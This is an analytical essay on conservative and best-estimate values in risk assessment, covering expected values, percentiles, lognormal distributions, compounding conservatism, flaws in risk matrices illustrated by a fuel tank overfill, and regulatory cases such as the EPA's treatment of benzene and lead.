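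The Forum again recommends labelling such assumptions and running a best-estimate analysis beside the conservative one. This is harder in a risk matrix, where a company may use the same cell to screen a hazard, rank it and decide who must approve it. Assessors could record a conservative rating for screening and a best-estimate rating for ranking, but the company would then need a rule for which rating managers must use. Otherwise, managers could choose whichever suited them.

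## What probability theory settles

The four positions differ partly in their values and partly in their arithmetic. Probability theory can settle the arithmetic, but only after someone specifies the decision the estimate is for. A manager deciding whether to buy a particular safeguard needs a different number from a manager deciding how large to build one.

### Whether to buy a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent an accident that causes a loss L. The accident has probability p, and the assessors are unsure of p. For any one value of p, the expected loss without the safeguard is p × L. Averaging over all the values that p might take gives E[p] × L, where E[p] is the mean of p. The safeguard is therefore worth buying if:

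E[p] × L > C

The spread of p does not appear in the formula. Suppose the loss is £10 million, and there is a 90% chance that p is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The mean of p is 0.59%, so the expected loss is £59,000. A manager who used the most likely value would calculate an expected loss of £10,000 and turn down a £50,000 safeguard that is worth having. If she used the 95th percentile, she would calculate £500,000 and buy a £200,000 safeguard that costs more than the true expected loss.

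This simplest argument for expected values depends on several assumptions. One is that the manager cares only about the expected loss. A small company that the accident would bankrupt can reasonably pay more. Another is that she must decide now, without waiting for a test that might reveal p.

Multiplying the mean probability by the mean loss gives the expected loss only if the probability and the size of the loss are uncorrelated. Suppose a plant's pipework is equally likely to be sound or corroded. If it is sound, a leak has a probability of 1% and costs £1 million. If it is corroded, a leak has a probability of 5% and costs £5 million. Multiplying the means gives £90,000, but the true expected loss is £130,000, because corrosion makes a leak both more likely and more expensive.

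A mean annual probability can also mislead over longer periods. Suppose a plant is equally likely to have no flaw or to have a hidden flaw with a 10% chance of destroying it each year. The mean is 5% a year. Treating that as a constant risk gives a 64% chance of losing the plant within 20 years, but the right answer is 44%, half of the 88% chance for a flawed plant. Ten plants that either all have the flaw or all lack it have the same expected number of accidents in their first year as ten unrelated plants with a 5% risk each, but about three times the chance of three or more accidents, which matters to anyone who especially dreads catastrophes.

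The cost C is often uncertain too, and should also be a mean. Finkel describes a 1974 study in which the American plastics industry claimed that a proposed workplace limit on vinyl chloride would force PVC manufacturers to raise prices by about 80% or shut down. By April 1975, the major producers expected price increases of about 5%.

He also doubted that people treat uncertain probabilities as the formula requires. They would have to be indifferent between a known risk of 1 in 100,000 and an even chance of either 2 in 100,000 or no risk, and he cited psychologists who had challenged the idea that they are. If people prefer the known risk, a regulator who followed that preference would spend more to prevent each expected death from a poorly understood risk than from a familiar one. This is consistent with probability theory, but she would save fewer lives for the same money.

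### How large to build it

Suppose a site must build a basin for contaminated water before it flushes out an old system, and nobody knows how much water will come out. The basin costs £1,000 per cubic metre, and every cubic metre that overflows does £20,000 of damage to a river. An extra cubic metre of basin prevents that damage only if the water fills it, so it is worth adding as long as the chance of that is above £1,000/£20,000, or 5%. The best size is therefore the 95th percentile of the water volume.

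In general, if each unit of shortfall costs u and each unit of excess costs o, the best size is the value that the true quantity has a probability of u/(u + o) of not exceeding. For the basin, o is £1,000 and u is £19,000, since the site saves £1,000 on each cubic metre that it fails to build. The 95th percentile is thus right when a shortfall costs 19 times as much per unit as an excess. If the volume is lognormal (a skewed distribution described below), with a median of 100 cubic metres and a geometric standard deviation of 2, the best sizes are:

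| Damage per cubic metre of overflow | Best percentile | Best size (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 50th | 100 |
| £4,000 | 75th | 160 |
| £20,000 | 95th | 313 |
| £100,000 | 99th | 501 |

The mean volume is 127 cubic metres, which is the best size only if the damage happens to be about £2,700.

Finkel also read the 95th percentile as a judgement that underestimates are 19 times as bad as overestimates. He added that percentiles account for the size of an error only indirectly, but the ratio makes sense only if larger errors cost more. If every underestimate cost £19 and every overestimate £1, regardless of size, the cheapest estimate would be the highest possible value.

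He illustrated the mean with the "newsboy's problem", in which a newspaper seller must order papers before knowing demand. If demand turns out to be 100, ordering 10 or 190 is a worse mistake than ordering 99 or 101. But if the seller's costs are proportional to the error, the best order is a percentile of his probability distribution for demand, and that percentile is the median when being one paper short costs as much as having one left over. The mean is best when costs rise with the square of the error, so that missing by 90 papers costs 8,100 times as much as missing by one.

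The percentile rule is limited because it assumes the safeguard will be needed, as this site's basin was certain to be, and many safeguards may never be used. If the basin were for water from fighting a fire, and a fire had a 10% chance of happening in the basin's lifetime, each extra cubic metre would prevent a tenth as much expected damage. The best size would fall from the 95th percentile of the volume to the median. If the assessors were unsure of the likelihood of a fire, only its mean would matter. A team designing this basin would therefore need the mean likelihood to choose the right percentile for the volume.

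The rule also fails when the loss jumps at a threshold. If any overflow would close the site at a cost of £20 million, the manager has to compare the price of each extra cubic metre with how much it reduces the chance of an overflow. With the same distribution, the best size is about 550 cubic metres, at roughly the 99.3rd percentile, which she could not have worked out from a ratio of unit costs.

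Setting a limit on a pollutant means choosing an amount, but sometimes only the mean potency matters. Under the EPA's default model, cancers at low doses are roughly proportional to both the dose and the potency of the chemical, so the expected number of cancers from each extra tonne depends only on the mean potency. An official who weighs cancers against costs can therefore ignore the spread. She needs a percentile if the law requires her to ensure that nobody's risk exceeds some level, as the Clean Air Act's "ample margin of safety" arguably does. Much of the disagreement between Finkel and the advocates of expected values depends on which of these tasks the official has been given. Finkel's traveller to the airport needs a percentile because she is choosing how much time to allow.

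### When the mean is the higher number

Defenders of conservative estimates also argue mathematically that a percentile can sound more cautious than it is. Their argument relies on the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. Such a quantity is as likely to be at least ten times its median as it is to be at most a tenth of it.

Lognormal results are common in risk assessment because assessors multiply many inputs. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution. The product of independent lognormal inputs is exactly lognormal, but the Safety Case Forum overstates the result when it claims the same for normally distributed inputs.

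Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, which makes the geometric standard deviation exp(σ). Then:

mode = median × exp(−σ²)

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

95th percentile = median × exp(1.645σ)

Since σ² grows faster than σ, the mean eventually overtakes any percentile. It passes the 95th when σ²/2 exceeds 1.645σ, which happens when σ is above 3.29 and the geometric standard deviation is above about 27. With the median set at 1:

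| Geometric standard deviation | Mean | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Where the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 64th percentile |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 14 | 79th |
| 10 | 14 | 19 | 44 | 88th |
| 27 | 228 | 68 | 226 | 95th |
| 50 | 2,105 | 150 | 623 | 97th |

Finkel gives a real example of a mean far above the typical value. Radon, a radioactive gas, averaged about 10 picocuries per litre in a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, but only about one home in five exceeded that average. If the levels were lognormal, their geometric standard deviation was a little over 5.

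Finkel used "factor of 25" in two different senses. In 1994, he wrote that the mean and the 95th percentile are virtually the same when an estimate is uncertain by "a factor of 25", meaning a geometric standard deviation of 25. In 1989, he had used the phrase for a range that covers nearly the whole distribution, which corresponds to a geometric standard deviation of only 5. The mean is then about a quarter of the 95th percentile. A reader who confuses the two senses will think the mean exceeds the 95th percentile much more often than it does.

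A geometric standard deviation of 27 means the assessor knows very little. Her 5th and 95th percentiles would differ by a factor of about 50,000. The top 5% of values, the part of the distribution she knows least about, would contribute 95% of the mean.

Many real quantities have an upper limit. Suppose an accident has a median probability of 1 in 1,000, with a geometric standard deviation of 27. The formula gives a mean of 23%, slightly above the 95th percentile, but that mean includes impossible values above 100%. Capping those values at 100% lowers the mean to about 4%, a fifth of the 95th percentile. A dose is similarly limited by what the material on site could deliver. The argument is therefore safest for quantities with no natural ceiling near the plausible range.

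The same formulas limit how far a single high value can overstate the mean. For a lognormal quantity, the 95th percentile is never more than 3.9 times the mean. The ratio peaks at a geometric standard deviation of about 5 and is smaller at higher or lower deviations. An assessor who enters one 95th percentile instead of the mean will therefore overstate it by less than the width of a tenfold matrix category. Much larger overstatements can come from higher percentiles, mistakes, or multiplying several high values together.

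### Multiplying cautious inputs

Suppose an assessor multiplies three independent lognormal inputs, such as a chemical's concentration, its potency and the amount people take in. Each input has a 95th percentile ten times its median. If she enters all three 95th percentiles, her result is 1,000 times the median of the product.

The true 95th percentile of the product is much lower, because a high value of one input often coincides with a low value of another. On a logarithmic scale, each 95th percentile is one factor of ten above the median. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 95th percentile of the product is √3, or 1.73, factors of ten above its median. That is a multiple of 54. The possible choices compare as follows:

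| Values entered | Multiple of the median | Percentile of the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Three medians | 1 | 50th |
| Three means | 19 | 89th |
| One 95th percentile, two means | 71 | 96th |
| Two 95th percentiles, one mean | 266 | 99th |
| Three 95th percentiles | 1,000 | 99.8th |

Entering three 95th percentiles overstates the true 95th percentile by a factor of 19 and the mean by a factor of 53. With these inputs, the Safety Case Forum's rule of raising two inputs gives a result about five times the true 95th percentile. Raising only one comes much closer.

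An assessor who multiplies the means of independent quantities gets exactly the mean of their product, whatever their distributions. The same is not generally true of percentiles. If she enters medians and calls the result a best estimate, she understates the mean by a factor of 19. Using medians can thus cause about as large an error as using two high inputs, but in the opposite direction.

In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) calls the upward drift "creeping safety" and notes that it depends on the number of inputs. It also depends on how evenly the uncertainty is shared among them. If one input has a 95th percentile 100 times its median and two others have 95th percentiles 1.5 times theirs, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 225 times the median of the product. The product's true 95th percentile is 104 times its median, so the overstatement is only about twofold.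 Compounding is worst when an assessment contains many inputs of similar uncertainty.

Critics have exaggerated the effect of combining cautious inputs. Some reasoned that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the result has a 0.05⁵ chance of being too low, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel objected that this counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low, although one severe underestimate can outweigh four overestimates. He was right, but he compared the critics' figure for five inputs with the true figure for three, which is about 1 in 500. For five lognormal inputs of equal spread, the true chance is about 1 in 8,500. The critics' figure was too small by a factor of several hundred, but the estimate is still far more cautious than "95th percentile" suggests.

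Finkel's other reply is that if inputs are so uncertain that their 95th percentiles are below their means, multiplying more of these percentiles together gives a result further and further below the mean of the product. This is correct, but for lognormal inputs of equal spread it requires σ to be above 3.29. With a geometric standard deviation of 50, for example, the product of three 95th percentiles is about a fortieth of the mean. The reply does not hold for the inputs in the table, where σ is only 1.4.

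It also fails in Finkel's earlier example, which has three inputs, each with a geometric standard deviation of 10. The formulas confirm his point that the mean of the result is well above its true 95th percentile, putting them at 2,800 and 700 times the median. But multiplying the three separate 95th percentiles gives 86,000 times the median, about 30 times the mean. His example is a good argument against relying on the 95th percentile of the final result when uncertainty is very wide, but it does not justify raising every input.

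His best defence, which he put in a footnote, is that errors in different inputs may be related. Assessors who overlook an exposure route may underestimate both the concentration people encounter and the number of people exposed. If the logarithms of the three inputs in the table have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the true 95th percentile rises from 54 to about 280 times the median, and the mean rises from 19 to about 360 times the median. Entering three 95th percentiles then overstates the mean less than threefold, while entering three means understates it by a factor of 19. Before replacing high inputs with means, an assessor should ask whether one mistake could have lowered several of them.

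### Tests of compounding

Jamali tested the effect of setting every input at its upper bound, using an invented accident at a nuclear facility with lognormal inputs. The result was far above the calculated 95th percentile. He therefore recommends the mean as a reasonably conservative value for an uncertain input. Because the accident was invented, the calculation can confirm the arithmetic but not show how often real assessments go wrong.

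Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared how conservative the inputs are with how conservative the result is. Cullen simulated the risk, as in best estimate plus uncertainty, and checked where the single conservative estimate fell among the simulated results.

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, examined the EPA's guidance for Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The agency aimed to protect people at a "reasonable maximum exposure", but they found that its recommended assumptions compounded beyond that goal. In their view, the guidance led to much stricter clean-ups than the agency's chosen level of acceptable risk required. Modarres, Krahn and O'Brien (2021), in *Understanding and Effectively Managing Conservatisms in Safety Analysis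 of Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities*, applied a probabilistic method to two nuclear facilities and found that conservative estimates could exceed best estimates by a factor of ten or more.

The most striking example is perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that decision analysts estimated its risk using two options for each of three choices: a linear or nonlinear model, scaling by surface area or by weight, and data from mice or rats. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and standard EPA procedure would have used the highest.

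The highest estimate can be 35,000 times the lowest without being thousands of times too high. Suppose scientists think the two options for each of the three choices are equally likely, and that the choices are independent. The most alarming combination then has a probability of one in eight, so the agency's figure, the highest estimate, would be at most eight times the mean. The lowest estimate would be less than a four-thousandth of the mean. If scientists gave each alarming option only a 10% chance, the highest estimate could be up to 1,000 times the mean. Whether the agency was reckless with money depends on these probabilities, and Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that nobody could say which set of assumptions was best.

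Compounding best estimates can also understate a risk. The EPA used best estimates throughout when it reduced its risk estimate for methylene chloride. The two government scientists who reran the model drew a random value for every parameter and repeated this 1,000 times. Finkel reports that the 50th highest result, which estimates the 95th percentile, was more than ten times the agency's new figure. It was also about 1.5 times the old figure, so an agency that wanted the 95th percentile would have raised its estimate instead of cutting it.

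### Were past assessments too high?

All these tests compare an estimate with the analysts' own distribution, which may be wrong. Scientists tend to be overconfident even about physical constants. As Finkel notes, new measurements of the speed of light repeatedly fell outside the limits scientists had put on the old ones. If an assessor claims a geometric standard deviation of 3 when 5 would be justified, her "95th percentile" has a 13% chance of being too low, and her mean is half what it should be.

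A better test would compare predictions with what happened to people. In the comparison of 23 substances described earlier, cancer potencies estimated from animals agreed on average with those measured in humans. Finkel cited this and several other studies in 1994 as evidence that existing estimates were "not markedly conservative". Potency estimates that were cautious at every step should have come out too high on average, so some steps were probably less cautious than they looked. For example, researchers at Harvard fitted curves to animal data and found that for many chemicals the risk rose more steeply at low doses than at high ones. The EPA's supposedly cautious straight line would then underestimate the risk at low doses. For vinyl chloride, the curve flattened at high doses because they overwhelmed the enzymes that turn it into a more potent carcinogen.

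Differences between people may matter more. Finkel estimates that one person in twenty is about 25 times as susceptible as the typical person, which implies that mean susceptibility is about seven times the median. An animal test that correctly predicts the typical person's risk would therefore understate the number of cancers about sevenfold. Even if laboratory animals are more sensitive than 95% of people, the test would overstate the number less than fourfold. Both figures depend heavily on Finkel's estimate, which is preliminary.

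The critics had better examples on exposure, which the agreement on potency does not cover. In the late 1970s, the EPA gave priority to regulating benzene from plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical. Its early estimates of their emissions were about five times its final ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that the agency used weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions that trap pollution near the ground are common. A later industry analysis with local data suggested that this alone made the estimates more than 50% too high on average. The industry analysis is not a neutral source, but the EPA made the fivefold correction itself.

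Finkel answered with studies showing that models of how pollutants spread often predicted concentrations below the measured ones, especially over complicated terrain. Better data could also reveal errors in both directions at the same plant. At a copper smelter in Tacoma, the EPA cut its estimate of arsenic from the main stacks by a factor of about four, but found that it had underestimated the arsenic leaking from valves and similar sources by a factor of about two. The two corrections roughly cancelled out because the leaks were much closer to the ground, where people breathe.

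## How the choice of estimate moves a risk in the matrix

Suppose a company stores petrol in a tank that overfills 0.003 times a year, or about once in 330 years. Most overfills end in a spill that staff clean up, but about one in 100 leads to an explosion that kills several people. The frequency of a fatal overfill is therefore 0.003 × 0.01, or 3 in 100,000 a year. This is the assessors' median estimate, so they think the true frequency is equally likely to be higher or lower.

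The tank is invented, but a similar accident happened in December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield, a British fuel terminal, and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. Estimates for such accidents are often poor. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that site operators had sent to the British regulator after the explosion. Most of the studies used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain, and only one tested how sensitive its result was to an input.

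### One tank, three columns

The company's matrix has five likelihood columns, each a factor of ten wide. If the frequency of a fatal overfill is lognormal, its spread determines where the other estimates fall. With a geometric standard deviation of 3, about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of three of the median, and with one of 10, within a factor of ten. The estimates fall in these columns, with frequencies per year:

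| Geometric standard deviation | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 5th percentile | Median and mean | 95th percentile | |
| 10 | 5th percentile | | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |

With the wider spread, the mean is about 4 in 10,000 a year and the 95th percentile is about 1.3 in 1,000. Suppose that, for an accident this severe, a manager may accept a risk in the third column, must add a safeguard for one in the fourth, and must stop deliveries to the tank for one in the fifth. The median falls in the third column, the mean in the fourth and the 95th percentile in the fifth, so the company's response depends only on which estimate its assessors enter. With the narrower spread, the median and mean fall in the same column and the 95th percentile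 is one column higher.

These results also depend on where the median falls within its column. The tank's median is a factor of 3.3 below the upper boundary, so the 95th percentile crosses that boundary once the geometric standard deviation exceeds about 2.1, and the mean crosses it above about 4.7. If the median were 9 in 100,000, just below the boundary, a geometric standard deviation of 3 would be enough to put the mean in the next column.

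Suppose a company has many scenarios whose medians are spread evenly across the columns on a logarithmic scale. If each has a geometric standard deviation of 3, switching from medians to means moves about one scenario in four up a column, and switching to 95th percentiles moves nearly four in five. If each has a geometric standard deviation of 10, either switch moves every scenario up at least one column, and switching to 95th percentiles moves about two thirds of them up two.

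The assessors might know the overfill rate well and doubt only the 1 in 100 chance that an overfill is fatal. The frequency of fatal overfills then cannot exceed the overfill rate of 0.003 a year. Capping the wider distribution at that value lowers its mean to about 2 in 10,000 a year, which is still in the fourth column.

Caution compounds if the team enters a 95th percentile for both the frequency and the number of deaths. Teams can do this without noticing because they fill in each axis separately.

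### The wrong frequency for the worst outcome

The mismatch described earlier for the warehouse fire can move the tank's rating just as far. The assessors choose "several deaths" as the worst credible consequence, then ask how often the tank overfills and enter 0.003 a year. That rating would be right only if every overfill killed several people. It overstates the risk by a factor of 100 and moves it up two columns.

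The tank then lands in the same cell as it would if the team had used the 95th percentile with the wider spread, so a manager cannot tell from the cell whether the team was cautious or mistaken. With the narrower spread, the chance of a frequency that high is only about 1 in 70,000 under the assessors' own distribution.

In *Risk Assessment Matrices*, process safety engineer Childs (2022) suggests that the layout of a matrix may contribute to this mistake. When likelihood is on the horizontal axis, people may choose it before they have fully defined the consequence. Childs advises teams to define the scenario and choose the consequence category before the likelihood.

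The right frequency also depends on whether the team wants the rating to include safeguards. Childs says that the frequency of the initiating event may be appropriate for a rating that ignores them, but a rating that includes them needs the frequency of the final outcome. However, it is unclear what ignoring safeguards means. *The Matrix Reloaded*, a guide to matrices by the consultancy Risktec, uses driving as an example. Someone rating the risk without safeguards could assume an unlicensed driver in an unsound car. If they instead assume a licensed driver in a roadworthy car, it is hard to justify leaving out the seat belts.

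Childs also accepts that a team may deliberately leave out the probability of ignition to be conservative, but unless the team records this choice, nobody can tell whether the omission was deliberate or a mistake.

One remedy is to rate each outcome with its own frequency. Suppose that 9 overfills in 100 cause a fire but no explosion, and that the other 90 cause only a spill. With invented costs, the outcomes compare as follows:

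| Outcome | Frequency per year | Cost | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion with several deaths | 3 in 100,000 | £50 million | £1,500 |
| Fire | 2.7 in 10,000 | £10 million | £2,700 |
| Spill | 2.7 in 1,000 | £200,000 | £540 |

The fire contributes more to the expected cost than the explosion. Childs warns that teams often miss outcomes like this, which are less severe but more frequent than the worst case. A team that paired the cost of the explosion with the frequency of all overfills would calculate £150,000 a year, more than 30 times the correct total for all three outcomes.

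The other remedy is to multiply by the conditional probability, writing "0.003 × 0.01" beside the rating and entering the product. This puts the explosion in the same cell as the first remedy does, and a reviewer who learns more about ignition can change the 0.01 without redoing the rest. But it covers only one outcome, so the team must still rate the fire separately.

Teams can also make the opposite mistake of dividing up a single outcome. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and warns that each resulting accident will appear to have a lower risk. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, lists five ways to overfill a tank. The level gauge may read low, staff may open the valves to the wrong tank or miscalculate the free space, the ship may send too much fuel, or the inlet valve may fail to close. If each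 caused a fifth of the fatal overfills, each would have a frequency of 6 in 1,000,000 a year, and all five would be placed one column too low. Chambers has seen many studies that considered only one cause. A team should therefore rate each outcome separately but add up the frequencies of all its causes.

### Rounding up four times

Assessors who work in powers of ten can also move a risk by rounding. Suppose they calculate the tank's frequency from four factors. The level control fails 0.2 times a year, and the automatic shut-off fails to respond 1.5% of the time, which together give 0.003 overfills a year. The vapour explodes after 5% of overfills, and people are close enough to die in 20% of explosions, which together give the 1 in 100:

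0.2 × 0.015 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00003

To be safe, the assessors round each factor up to the next power of ten:

1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01

The result is more than 300 times too high. It is also impossible on their own figures, because fatal overfills would be three times as frequent as overfills.

None of the four roundings looks extreme, since the largest is less than sevenfold. On a logarithmic scale, rounding a factor up to the next power of ten adds at most one column width, and half a column on average if the factors are evenly spread. Four roundings therefore add about two columns on average. Together, they have a 23 in 24 chance of overstating the risk more than tenfold and a one in two chance of overstating it more than a hundredfold.

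If the assessors multiply first and round up once, they add at most one column. They could instead round each factor to the nearest power of ten on the logarithmic scale, which removes the upward bias but still leaves rounding error. For the tank, this method gives 1 in 100,000, a third of the unrounded figure.

### Coarse cells and reversed rankings

A matrix can rank risks wrongly even when every estimate is exact. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, a problem known as range compression, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

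*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of such a reversal from Cox and his colleagues. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. But a one-ounce spill counts as negligible and a ten-pound spill as marginal or even critical, so the first fault is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second. The ranking is wrong if the damage depends on the total amount of fuel, but less clearly wrong if one large spill does more harm than many small ones.

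Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, that is, when more frequent hazards tend to be milder. Eight to Late (2009), a blog, explains that ranking the risks at random would then work better than using the matrix, and notes that this kind of correlation is common. The outcomes of the tank overfilling follow this pattern. As a simpler example, suppose one accident has a frequency of 9 in 100,000 a year and kills nine people, while another has a frequency of 11 in 100,000 a year and kills one. The second is in a higher frequency column, but the first causes more than seven times as many expected deaths.

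Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, recommends logarithmic axes as a remedy for the flaws of risk matrices. These axes limit how badly a matrix can misorder hazards, but some errors remain. If the categories on both axes are a factor of ten wide and each diagonal has its own risk level, the matrix can put two hazards in the wrong order only when they are on neighbouring diagonals and the larger risk is less than ten times the smaller. If hazards are also spread evenly within their cells on the logarithmic scale, about one in 24 pairs on neighbouring diagonals is in the wrong order. Inconsistent estimates can cause larger errors. If one team enters the median for a tank and another enters the 95th percentile for an identical tank, their figures differ by a factor of 44 under the wider spread.

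Companies can also lose the benefit of logarithmic axes when they score the cells. Many number their categories and multiply the two numbers, so likelihood 1 with severity 4 gets the same score as likelihood 2 with severity 2. If each category is ten times the one below, the first risk is ten times larger. Adding the numbers preserves the difference, giving 5 and 4, and the Ministry of Defence reproduces a shipping matrix that does this. With multiplication, raising the likelihood by one category to be cautious also adds four points to a risk of severity 4 but only one point to a risk of severity 1.

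Critics also doubt that different people will choose the same category. According to Nicholls and Carroll, Nijs Jan Duijm argues that qualitative assessments with discrete categories are too subjective. Duijm recommends diagrams with continuous axes. Krisper cites a car safety standard with one category for situations that happen a few times a year and another for those that happen once a month or more. A situation that happens six times a year could arguably go in either. In a borderline case, a lower score can halve the effort of developing the product. Primatech's *Designing Risk Matrices* warns that analysts torn between two categories may feel justified in choosing the less demanding one.

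Risktec replies to the critics that the exact cell should not matter much, and that a company whose decisions depend on it should use a more detailed method. This is good advice for a company that uses its matrix to start a discussion. But the exact cell matters when company rules assign a response to each cell, as they do for the tank.

### What a conservative rule mends and worsens

If the company tells every team to enter the 95th percentile, analysts who are torn between two columns can no longer choose the lower one just because they are unsure. Teams also use the same kind of estimate for similar tanks, although their distributions may still differ. The rule most affects severe, unlikely accidents, whose risks Primatech considers the most uncertain in a matrix. For the tank with the wider spread, the 95th percentile at least draws attention to a danger that the median does not show.

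But the rule can also reverse correct rankings. Suppose a pump at the same site causes equally deadly accidents at a well-established rate of 6 in 10,000 a year, with a 95th percentile of 8 in 10,000. The tank's mean is about 4 in 10,000, so the pump is the larger expected risk. Means put both in the fourth column. Medians put the tank one column below the pump, which gets the order right but greatly exaggerates the difference. The 95th percentiles put the tank one column above the pump, which gets the order wrong.

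A conservative rule also worsens range compression by crowding risks into the highest columns, where managers cannot tell them apart. Nicholls and Carroll think such ties matter most in the middle region of the matrix, because every intolerable risk needs action and no broadly acceptable risk does. They also describe how cautious ratings in a hazard study can misdirect the next stage of analysis. An event the team rated intolerable may prove broadly acceptable, while others it set aside as tolerable prove riskier.

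Conservative estimates may also duplicate caution already built into the matrix. Some companies are especially averse to severe accidents, so they extend the intolerable region to cover those with very low frequencies. Nicholls and Carroll ask whether this leads to over-engineered plants. A team that enters 95th percentiles in such a matrix adds a second margin.

### Showing uncertainty in the matrix

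The company could instead shade every cell that the risk might plausibly occupy. For the tank, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile covers three columns with the narrower spread and all five with the wider one. The shading shows managers how uncertain the assessors are, but not which response to apply. Managers also need to know what the edges of the range mean. Goerlandt and Reniers criticise Duijm, who draws a box around each risk on a continuous diagram, for not making clear what the limits represent. A box can also look more alarming than it should. If its upper edges are the 95th percentiles of frequency and consequence, and the two are independent, the chance that both exceed those values is only 1 in 400.

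A range is more useful if the assessors mark a central cell within it, much as Duijm marks the expected value inside each box. Managers can then apply the response for the marked cell and still see how far off that rating might be. But the assessors have to say which central value they marked, since the tank's median and mean are in different columns when the spread is wide. Goerlandt and Reniers warn that expected values can be very misleading when a distribution is heavily skewed. One of their proposals is a box plot, which shows the median, the quartiles and the extremes. For the tank with the wider spread, the upper quartile is about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, and the mean is three times that, so it is outside the box. A manager who wants to compare expected losses would need the mean marked as well.

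Neither display shows how good the evidence is, so the assessors would have to add a separate grade for the strength of knowledge.

The simplest option is a rule that moves a rating up one category when the evidence is weak. Unlike a display, it changes the required response even if the manager ignores uncertainty. There is some support for erring towards protection in such cases. The consultants who wrote most of the overfill studies generally recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling, and Chambers and colleagues considered this a good position given the weaknesses they had found.

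Moving a risk up one column, like applying any uniform margin, gives the right correction only by luck. If the team started from the median, the move has about the same effect as switching to the mean when the geometric standard deviation is between 8 and 9. For the tank, the rule gives the same column as the mean for any geometric standard deviation between about 5 and 14, but the result is one column too high at 3 and one too low at 30. If the team had already entered the mean or the 95th percentile, the rule would count the same uncertainty twice.

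The rule can also impose requirements that teams cannot meet by adding safeguards. Primatech points out that an extra safeguard usually lowers the likelihood of an accident but not its severity, and that teams often put severe scenarios in the lowest likelihood column already. It therefore says that scenarios in that column should require no further action. If weak evidence automatically moves a scenario out of that column, only better evidence will move it back, however many safeguards the team adds.

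A company can combine the first two displays by basing the response on the mean, shading the range, and requiring further investigation whenever the range reaches a column with a stricter response. With the wider spread, the tank would get another safeguard because of its mean. Its 95th percentile is in the column where deliveries must stop, so the assessors would also have to find out whether one overfill in 100 is the right figure.

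## Effects on priorities, spending and safety

Whether moving a risk up a matrix makes anyone safer depends on what the organisation does about the new rating and what it gives up to pay for it. Nichols and Zeckhauser suspected that conservative estimates raised both costs and overall risk, but in 1986 they called the effect on risk an open question. Most of the evidence consists of worked examples and single cases. The best measurements, from American waste sites, cover estimates and spending but not health.

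### Reversed priorities

A regulator can misjudge which risk is largest if assessors exaggerate some risks by a larger factor than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a substance A that is twice as dangerous as a substance B. Assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, so B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who relies on these estimates will control B first, even though A is more dangerous. If A and B are competing pesticides, banning B increases the total danger because farmers will use more of A.

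The numbers are invented, but Nichols and Zeckhauser give reasons to expect some risks to be exaggerated more than others even when all assessors follow the same guidelines. The EPA relied on the most sensitive animals tested, so the bias grew with the number of species tested. Counting benign tumours inflated the estimates for some chemicals more than for others. The amount of uncertainty also varies between fields. In the debate over air bags, analysts considered a twofold difference between estimates of lives saved very large, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. Using the high end of the range therefore greatly raises the apparent danger of a chemical but hardly changes the estimate for air bags.

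Finkel's remedy of holding the level of conservatism constant is only partial, because the same percentile can be much further from the mean for one risk than for another. Whipple (1986), in *Dealing With Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, thinks assessors may be able to rank carcinogens reasonably well if the estimates share the same cautious assumptions. Estimates for coal and nuclear power share no such assumptions, so he would compare their means. Whipple mentions the ban on the sweetener cyclamate, which led people to use more saccharin, as a possible real case of reversal. The risks of both sweeteners were so uncertain that nobody could say whether the change did harm.

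A better documented case is the EPA's decision in 1985 to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. The agency estimated that 150,000 fewer children would have potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood. It thought the rule might also prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men, and put the total benefits at at least three times the costs. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

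The EPA had estimated the two risks very differently. For benzene, it started from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million, drew a straight line down to the few parts per billion found in ordinary air, and applied the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only effects that epidemiologists had documented at or near current exposures. It left out children below the official danger level, although many studies suggested they might be harmed too. Among adults, it counted only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered them. Nichols and Zeckhauser say treating lead like benzene would have produced estimates many times higher.

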